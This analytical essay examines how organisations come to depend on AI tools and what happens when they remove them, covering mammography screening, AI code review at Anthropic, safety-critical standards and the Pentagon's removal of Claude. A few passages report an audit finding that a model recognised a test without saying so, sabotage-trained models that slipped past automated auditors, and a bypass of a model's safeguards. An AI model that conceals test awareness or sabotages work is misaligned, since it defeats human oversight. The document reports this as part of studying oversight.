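| Readings | 115,500 | 207,500 |
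| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 155 | 176 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

A programme that went back to full double reading would need about 92,000 extra readings for every 100,000 women. That is an 80% increase, because the workload had been cut by 44%. Most of the trial's 16 radiologists read somewhat more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. If each extra radiologist read 5,000, the programme would need 18 more. At an assumed minute per reading, the extra work would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time job, but it has to be done by qualified people who also have other patients.

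This obstacle would exist even if no radiologist had lost any skill, and it can grow every year. Suppose a programme of this size starts with just enough readers for double reading, about 41 at 5,000 readings each. With AI it needs only 23, so it stops replacing those who leave. If 5% leave each year, it will be about nine readers short of what double reading requires after five years, and about 18 short after eleven. Managers would have to count readers to see the shortage, because a skills test would not reveal it.

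Organisations also find new uses for the time a tool frees. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists could spend it on more complex work with patients. That would help patients, but once they depend on that time, going back to double reading means taking it away from them.

According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries already struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few breast radiologists, so AI isn't responsible for the whole shortage. A hospital that adopts AI after failing to recruit a second reader couldn't have continued double reading. AI adds to the shortage only if the hospital then cuts posts or trains fewer people than it would have without AI. One American radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that European programmes may consider ending double reading because of staff shortages. If many do so together,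 none will be able to solve its shortage by hiring from the others.

On present evidence, a Swedish programme that can't go back to working without AI is dependent on it but not locked in, because the AI still has a clear advantage. That advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The trial also kept double reading for half of the women, which made software failures easy to handle. The 342 examinations that the AI failed to analyse went to two readers. A programme that used AI for everyone might not have those readers available.

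### Certification and integration

Once staff build their procedures around a tool, they can't remove it just by switching it off. In the MASAI trial, the AI's scores appeared in the radiologists' worklists and determined how many people read each mammogram. Readers also had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Without the scores, staff would need new worklists and new rules for recalls. Other systems may store results in a format only the tool can produce, so any software that uses those results would also need changing.

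Official approval also makes a tool harder to remove. In many safety-critical fields, an organisation has to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the safety case for a screening programme rests on evidence that one radiologist with AI finds at least as many cancers as two without it. If the programme removes the AI, the argument no longer applies, because nobody has shown that one radiologist alone is good enough. The programme has to restore the second radiologist or make a new safety case. Removing the tool is then a regulated change, like introducing it, and recertification can delay the removal, as it did at the Pentagon.

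Approval costs can produce hysteresis even without any loss of skill or staff. Suppose each change of procedure costs £200,000 in testing and paperwork, which managers spread over five years at £40,000 a year. They will adopt AI only if it saves more than £40,000 a year compared with double reading. Once they have adopted it, they will go back only if double reading would save more than that. If neither method saves more than £40,000 a year over the other, the programme keeps the one it already has. If going back also means recruiting and training readers, the AI has to perform even worse before managers give it up.

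Evidence about one version of a tool may not hold for the next. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares this with version 2.1 on mammograms from women whose screening had detected cancer. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of these women, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rules, more of them would therefore get a second reader with the newer version. The trial didn't test the newer version with those rules, so a regulator might reasonably want new evidence even for this apparent improvement. A hospital could then keep an older version because the approval covers only that one.

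These obstacles also have a purpose. The rules that slow the removal of a failing tool also stop a hospital from hastily removing a good one, and they slow the adoption of bad tools. They protect whatever method the regulator has already approved, which in Germany is still two human readers.

### Epic's sepsis tool

The sepsis prediction tool from the medical records company Epic shows that a tool can spread widely on weak evidence and still be fairly easy to drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the tool scored 0.63 on a standard measure of accuracy when researchers tested it independently. This means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

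Hospitals that already used Epic's records could add the tool without buying a separate system, which probably helped it spread. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that doctors can recognise an obviously wrong alert at the bedside, but that routine use didn't reveal the tool's poor performance across patients as a whole. A hospital might therefore keep the tool for years, even with no switching cost, because nobody had measured how well it worked.

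The University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, when changes in its patients during the pandemic set off too many false ones. It could do this while keeping Epic's records system, and its doctors and nurses could still recognise sepsis themselves. Leaving the records system would have been far more difficult, but that is vendor lock-in, and it would be just as difficult if the system contained no AI.

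## Does AI-written work make AI review unavoidable?

AI that writes software or safety analyses increases the amount of work to review, because it produces far more than people could write themselves, whereas AI that reads mammograms doesn't change how many women come for screening. If reviewers can't read all the AI-written work, the organisation may give the review to AI as well. It then can't return to human review without giving up some of the output.

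### A review queue

Suppose a team of 20 engineers writes 100 changes to its software each week, and a colleague takes 30 minutes to review each one. Review takes 50 hours a week, or two and a half hours per engineer. The team then adopts an AI tool that writes most of the code, and output rises to 800 changes a week. Reviewing them all would take 400 hours, half of the team's working time. If each engineer can spare only five hours a week, the team can review 200 changes, and the backlog grows by 600 every week.

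The number of reviewers the team needs is

changes per week × hours per review ÷ hours each reviewer can spare

This gives 10 reviewers before the AI tool and 80 after it.

The team could spend seven and a half minutes on each change instead of 30, but that is too little for anything complicated. It could limit how much the AI writes. Or it could have AI review everything and ask people to read only the riskiest tenth, which would take them 40 hours a week. The last option is tempting because the team keeps all of its new output and spends less time on review than it did originally.

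If the AI reviewer turns out to miss serious bugs, the team must either find 60 more engineers to help with review or cut its output to 200 changes a week to go back to human review of every change. Even 200 changes a week is twice what the team produced before it had AI, so it could go back. It is stuck only if it can't do without the other 600 changes, perhaps because it has promised them to customers or because its competitors work just as fast.

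Code that nobody has read makes it harder to return to human review. At 720 unread changes a week, the team accumulates 36,000 in a 50-week year. Reading them would take 18,000 hours, which is all of the team's review time for about three and a half years. This is an upper limit, since later changes replace earlier ones and the team could read the finished program instead. But the backlog grows with every year of use, as one would expect in lock-in, even if no engineer has lost any skill.

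### Review at an AI developer

Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate, rose from about 2,500 per day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Even at five minutes per change, reading them all would have taken 26 full-time people in May and more than 300 in September.

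The Claude Code team moved most of its code reading to AI. Before an engineer submits a change, Claude tests it and a second AI agent reviews it without seeing the first agent's conversation. More agents then look for bugs and security flaws, and unresolved findings block the change. Another AI system rates the risk and decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Documentation changes can go through without human approval, while ordinary product changes need one person's approval, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

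The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It has deliberately chosen to do without a second human reader, as long as the number of failures doesn't rise. IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that slow human review could become a bottleneck.

From June to September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the figures come from a company that sells AI code review, there was no comparison group, and Claude may have been writing better code by September. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team still undid about a fifth more changes in total. Neither the share nor the total undone reflects bugs that nobody has noticed.

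Anthropic would probably lose a lot by giving up AI altogether. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI is likely responsible for most of the increase, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

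If AI accounts for between half and all of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, the company would lose between a quarter and half of its current pace without AI. This is only an inference, because METR didn't observe the company working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

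Giving up only AI review should slow a company less than giving up AI coding too, since engineers could keep writing code with AI, at a pace human reviewers can match. They would produce far less code, but the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic says its engineers now produce eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that eight times as much code means each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the code is as good as before. A company that dropped its least useful changes might therefore lose a much smaller share of its progress than of its code, though nobody has published a test of this.

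### AI that checks AI models

Developers also use AI to look for dangerous behaviour in their models before and after release. Anthropic's tools include Petri, which audits a model's behaviour automatically, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

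Hiring more people would not remove the need for a tool that translates a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If Anthropic came to rely on them, it would depend on AI, but "lock-in" would be a poor description because people never did this job without AI.

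People still have to read what the models write. In tests of models trained to commit sabotage, automated auditors working alone missed the subtle cases, and people had to review the transcripts manually to catch them, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

AI checkers can also add to the workload. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei described as typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If each issue took an engineer two hours to confirm and fix, that would be about 20 years of work for one person. An organisation with that many issues has a strong reason to let AI fix them too, and then review the fixes.

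### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The Decoder reports that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. The company's engineers had presumably missed those bugs, so the figure is some evidence that AI is useful alongside human review, but not that AI can replace it. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, people catch 70, and AI would catch 10 of the remaining 30. People and AI together catch 80. AI alone might catch anywhere from 10 to 80, depending on how many of the first 70 it would also have found. A company needs to know that number to decide whether it can do without human reviewers.

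AI review can also change what people look for. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experts review programs with or without an AI-generated review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems but did not find serious ones more often, and they saved no time. If the same happens at work, a person who reviews a change after seeing the AI's review is a weaker safeguard than one who reviews it first. The engineers who learned a coding library with AI and then struggled to diagnose errors might be weaker safeguards still.

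A more basic worry is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors an AI author makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The study did not test code review, so the 60% figure can't be applied directly to bugs.

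Shared errors limit what a company can gain from repeated review. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of bugs. The table compares two cases. In the first, each further review by the same model has an independent chance of finding each bug. In the second, the model can never detect half of the missed bugs.

| Number of reviews | Bugs missed if errors are unrelated | Bugs missed if half are blind spots |
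|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% |

One change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That would help a lot if each round tended to miss different bugs, but very little after the first few rounds if they all tended to miss the same ones. Starting each reviewer with a fresh conversation stops it from inheriting the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, but the two still have the same training. Anthropic's agents also vote on each finding, which should reduce false alarms but may discard a real bug that only one agent recognised.

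A company could measure how often human and AI reviewers miss the same bugs by planting known bugs in a copy of its software and comparing which ones its engineers, its usual AI reviewer and a model from another company each miss. If the engineers catch many bugs that both models miss, the company has a good reason to keep human reviewers, even if they catch fewer bugs overall.

### Vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

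Most changes to Claude Code can't kill anyone, and the team can quickly undo a mistake. A mistake in a car's software can cause a crash, which the carmaker can't undo, so standards for safety-critical software specify more about who must do the checking.

The aviation standard DO-178C sorts software by how much harm a failure could do. Where a failure could bring down an aircraft, someone other than the developer must do many of the checks. A tool can do that person's work, but if nobody verifies its output, the manufacturer must first qualify the tool by showing that it works reliably in that setting. For cars, ISO 26262 requires reviewers to be more independent as the risk rises, up to people outside the department responsible for the product. American rules for medical devices long required design reviews to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. In 2026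 the regulator replaced those rules with an international standard, ISO 13485, which calls for specialists at design reviews but is less explicit about independence.

A program that records which lines of code the tests have run is fairly easy to qualify, because engineers can state exactly what it should report. A language model that looks for any kind of bug is much harder to qualify, because it may give different answers to the same question and each update could change what it misses. There seems to be no public case of an aviation authority accepting a language model's review in place of a person's for software that could bring down an aircraft. Manufacturers can still use AI as an extra check, because the human review remains.

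These rules keep the volume of AI-written changes from making AI review unavoidable. If a person has to review every change, a manufacturer gains little from an AI that writes eight times as many, because most of them will be left waiting for review. The rules' weakness is that managers may allow too little time for each review, as with radiologists who must read every scan.

Rob Alexander, who researches safety-critical systems at the University of York, gives another reason for keeping people involved. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) argues that engineers analyse hazards mainly to learn about the system, and that the documents they produce matter less. A finished hazard list doesn't show how much the engineers learned from writing it. If AI both writes and reviews the list, the manufacturer could have a flawless document but no engineer who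 understands how the machine might fail.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that code review has a similar purpose, since it spreads knowledge of the software through the team as well as catching bugs. InfoQ reports that, according to Anthropic, nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That is probably true of most large programs, including those written by hand. This lack of understanding becomes dangerous if it extends to the part that has just failed.

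### Can proofs replace human readers?

The best argument against worrying about this is that software can be checked without relying on a human or AI to read it. In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification that states precisely what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a small separate program checks every step. The checker rejects a bad proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof, and it doesn't matter whether the author and reviewer share blind spots.

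Proofs could also shorten the queue. If each of the team's 800 weekly changes came with a specification that took five minutes to read, reading all the specifications would take 67 of the 100 hours people have each week. Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests, under a supplement to DO-178C called DO-333.

But a proof covers only what the specification states. For a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the requirements might include:

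| Requirement | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The program never writes outside its own memory | Yes |
| It never orders a dose above the limit the nurse has set | Yes, if the specification is right |
| It orders the pump to stop within 50 milliseconds of an alarm | Only with an accurate model of the hardware's timing |
| The motor delivers the dose that the program orders | No, this requires physical tests |
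| The limit is safe for this patient | No, this is a medical judgement |
| A tired nurse will read the screen correctly | No, this requires trials with nurses |

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested the code of three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about how the proved parts interacted with the rest of the software. Human readers are therefore still useful, but they should spend their time on specifications and assumptions instead of on every line of code.

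Ordinary tests can cover some of what proofs leave out, such as whether the motor works, but they show only what happened in the cases engineers tried. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for the most dangerous failures in aircraft, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure. Tests written by AI can also repeat a mistake in the program. If a model writes a program that uses milligrams for a dose that should be in micrograms, the tests it writes may use milligrams too, and the program will pass them all.

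Proofs also affect how easily an organisation could stop using AI. The checker needs no AI, so an existing proof stays valid without it. But changing the program may require changing the proof, and proofs can be very long. The core of the seL4 operating system has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while its original proof had about 200,000. People wrote that proof and can maintain it. If a manufacturer's AI had written a proof that long, the manufacturer could safely keep using the software without the AI, but its engineers might be unable to update the proof when the software changed.

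## What happens when an organisation loses or removes the tool?

Organisations rarely take away a tool that works, so few cases show how people manage without one. The most detailed comes from an accounting firm, and it is useful because the firm withdrew a reliable tool after years of use and put nothing equivalent in its place. However, the tool was software that followed fixed rules, not AI, and mistakes could cause financial losses but not deaths.

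### An accounting firm withdraws its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants kept records of clients' buildings, machinery and vehicles, and worked out how much value each lost every year. Company accounts and tax returns follow different rules, so the accountants also had to track the gap between the two sets of figures. If a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's value each year in its accounts but €25,000 in its tax return, the two records differ by €45,000 after three years, and the accountant has to be able to explain why.

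In 2008 the firm began using specialised software for this work. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and filled in a report that looked just like the official tax form. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed, and it hardly ever went wrong. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted everyone to use the same software. The new system couldn't do this job, so the accountants had to do much of it in Excel and found that they no longer knew how to do it.

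The firm had therefore used the software for seven years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, says "over a decade". The seven-year figure is probably better, because it ties the start to a particular change of accounting system. Neither figure can show how fast the skill faded, because the researchers arrived after the software had gone.

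The researchers initially set out to ask about automation in general. In the first round of interviews, in November 2016, three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the software, so the researchers followed this up. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the company that made the software, and one at a national association of accounting firms. The 2018 paper used 18 interviews and identified only three people who had worked with both the old software and its replacement.

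Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change, so the evidence is mostly their recollections. People who have just lost a tool they liked may exaggerate how hard the work is without it. But accountants have little reason to falsely claim that they can't do their own jobs, and clients and tax officials noticed the errors that followed.

### "Shifting the burden"

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A difficult task creates pressure, which people can relieve in two ways. They can do the task attentively until practice makes it easier, which is slow, or hand it to software, which brings relief at once. Each response is a balancing loop, meaning that it reduces the pressure that triggered it.

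The quick solution also sets off two reinforcing loops. In the first, an accountant who relies on the software becomes complacent and pays less attention to what it does, the reports it produces and changes in tax law. As her skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives her more reason to leave it to the software. In the second, managers see the firm get more done with the same staff and see no errors, so they don't enforce training, and the accountants pay even less attention.

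The firm had taken some precautions. It assigned one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others, but a colleague recalled tuning out during the training because the software would handle any changes. The software could also explain how it had reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because having them available was reassuring. The accountant who ran the training left soon after managers decided to drop the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

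The researchers built this model from the same interviews it explains. They then showed it to professional accountants, who found it relevant to their work, but this doesn't test whether each loop operates as described. The first loop may also have had little effect, because the software did nearly the whole task from the start, so reliance could hardly increase. The loops seem to explain why nobody noticed the loss better than they explain why use grew.

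### Three things the firm had lost

One accountant, whom the researchers call Sue, had years of experience with fixed assets but had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Another, Amy, had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. A refresher course might therefore have been enough for Sue but not for Amy.

The firm had also lost track of what the software did. When managers were preparing the new system, the accountants couldn't say which features it needed, because they didn't know all the steps the old one took. One step was allocating the differences between the accounts and the tax records, which nobody did after the switch. The errors emerged months later, when balance sheets stopped matching and clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's maker to fix them.

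This third loss is the hardest to guard against with a skills test, because managers would have had to know that somebody needed to allocate the differences before they could test whether staff were able to. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, found out how bad things were only when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and the accountant said they came from the software.

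### How the accountants relearned the work

The accountants could still open old client records in the withdrawn software, so they compared its past results with their own calculations. They copied its report form into Excel and worked backwards from the answers to the method. They also read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent its accountants on courses run by the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not disappear again.

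By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, between a year and a half and two and a half years after the firm stopped using the software sometime in 2015. Lambiotte's illustrative model of skill loss assumes that skills adapt over about five weeks. But some of the firm's delay came before anyone knew there was something to relearn. Tax reports are also annual, so accountants get few chances to practise on them. A radiologist reads scans every day and might relearn faster, although a missed cancer can take longer to discover than a wrong tax form.

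The firm also had help that others might lack. The software's maker was still in business, the old records were still readable, and the rules were in print. A hospital whose AI supplier has gone bankrupt, as happened to one NHS trust, might have neither the supplier's help nor readable records. It would also have no printed rules to consult, because no manual explains how a neural network recognises a tumour.

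The accountants depended on the software, but the firm wasn't locked in, because the software still had its advantage and the managers were able to remove it. They removed it partly because they hadn't realised how much the accountants relied on it. Had they known, they might have kept it, and the firm would have looked more locked in. After the removal the work was fully manual, but once the accountants had recovered some skill, the firm tried to automate the more repetitive parts in the new system.

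### The Pentagon removes Claude

Claude, which the Pentagon removed in 2026, was used in work that can kill people. It was the first AI model approved for classified American military networks, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Claude mainly sifted through intelligence reports, summarised them and found patterns, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also ran inside Maven, a Palantir system that armed forces use to analyse intelligence and select targets.

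Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Talks broke down, and in early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on defence work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for a critical activity with no viable alternative, and only if the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk.

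Some parts of the armed forces could act sooner than others. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But three days earlier, the Pentagon's chief AI officer had said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

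The best account of how users reacted is a Reuters story from that month, published in Military Times. One official said staff were in some cases using tools like Excel to do by hand what Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Programmers had lost Claude Code and faced losing the AI agents they had built with it. Some staff were putting off the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

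In the same story, one contractor said that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of the software, because it had used Claude Code to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows.

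The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks (Reuters, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

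### How complete was the removal?

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all of the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By Michael's figure, the Pentagon missed its deadline unless the remaining 10% had exemptions. In October, a spokesperson said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

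Outsiders can't easily check these statements. The 90% could refer to systems, users or the amount of work, and there seems to be no public count of exemptions. In March, sources told CBS News and Reuters that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran after the designation. That is consistent with what officials said in September, because the order allowed six months, but it shows that use can continue long after a ban.

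Maven is the hardest part to judge. If it had moved months before September, the change took perhaps four months, far less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, the Pentagon may have shortened certification for a system it needed in wartime, or Palantir may have swapped the model first and left some of the rebuilding for later. Officials also had a reason to make the move look easy, because they were defending the designation in court. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they won that case on 25 September by two votes to one.

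There is also no public measurement of how the change affected the work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than both. In March, one contractor had called Claude the best and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both men were giving opinions, and the models had changed between their statements. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed this to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as AI agents and access to email, so it isn't a comparison between models.

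### Lock-in to a vendor, to AI, or to neither?

The Pentagon took about seven months to leave its supplier and needed an order from the top to do it. Users who preferred Claude would probably not have left by themselves. This was a fairly mild case of vendor lock-in, since a very large organisation replaced a deeply embedded product in less time than many hospitals in the NHS programme took to install one.

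The Pentagon's case wasn't one of lock-in to AI, because many users still saw an advantage in Claude and the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI rather than trying to work without it. Reuters reported that GenAI.mil had reached 1.3 million users by May. In September, one official had banned staff from bringing in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once.

There are signs of dependence on AI, though nobody has measured it. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If that is right, the military would have to consider far fewer targets if it went back to human analysts, just as a software team that gives up AI review has to write less code. The appeals court's majority also took seriously the risk that an overly restricted AI model could shut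 down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and that it should have several. Having several models makes it easier to leave any one supplier. It may also increase dependence on AI, because analysts never have to do the work themselves if another model always takes over when one fails.

### A withdrawal without warning

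Commanders had 180 days to give up Claude, but in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without notice. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

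The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

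No hospital, engineering firm or other safety-critical user seems to have published a measurement of how the loss affected its work. A large effect would be surprising, because customers had used Fable 5 for three days at most and the order did not affect older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's announcement, dates the Fable 5 launch to 9 June. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in important software had more to lose. They could compare how many flaws they found each week in June and July, but they had used the model so little beforehand that they would have almost no baseline.

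The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a customer's own use of a tool may give no warning that the tool will be withdrawn. A customer who used it only to summarise safety reports lost it because of a hacking technique that somebody else had found. Every other customer lost it on the same day. When a hospital's own server fails, it may be able to send scans to a neighbouring hospital, but if a supplier withdraws the model, the neighbour can't use it either.

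### Outages of AI and of clinical software

After an order from Italy's data protection authority in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing censorship more, so some of the programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT.

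The finding didn't hold up well. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, used data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code for a short while after the block, and that experienced ones did worse only on routine tasks. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, so few people could have forgotten how to program without it. Some beginners may have been wasting time on its bad suggestions before the block.

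Hospitals have a longer record of losing software, although usually not AI software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Jeffrey Tully and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption to online services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals monitored. More than half of the affected services were back within six hours. The study measured whether computers responded, not what happened to patients.

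Ransomware attacks, in which criminals disable a hospital's computers and demand payment, last longer. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) studied American patients insured by Medicare. About 3 in 100 of those admitted to hospital normally die there, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began. The economists estimate that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

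Those hospitals lost records, test results and schedules all at once, so the extra deaths can't be used to predict what losing an AI tool would do. But a sudden loss of software can evidently kill patients even when doctors and nurses still have their clinical skills, as they did there.

A written backup procedure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports about times when a hospital's records system was down (*Implications of electronic health record downtime*, 2018). In almost half of them, the hospital had no backup procedure or staff hadn't followed it. There seems to be no similar study of hospitals that lost AI for reading scans or predicting illness.

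### Comparing the cases

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial belongs in the same comparison, since its clinics removed the AI and the doctors then worked without it.

| Case | Time in use | Warning given | Substitute available | Skill left | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, 2015 | 7 years, or over 10 | Managers planned it | Excel and a general accounting system | Little, by the accountants' own account | 1.5 to 2.5 years until skills were clearly improving |
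| Pentagon, 2026 | About 8 months after the contract | 180 days | Other AI models | Not measured | About 7 months to change supplier |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older and rival AI models | Not measured | 19 days until access began to return |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Almost none | Web search, and ways around the block | Not measured | 2 working days in the first study, no general fall in the second |
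| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Varied | None | Paper records, where hospitals had prepared them | Not measured | Under 6 hours for more than half of services |
| Norwegian colonoscopy clinics | Months | Researchers planned it | None | Experienced doctors did about as well as before | No clear loss to recover from |

The times in the last column measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The accountants needed years to regain a skill, the Pentagon needed months to install another product, and Fable 5's users only had to wait.

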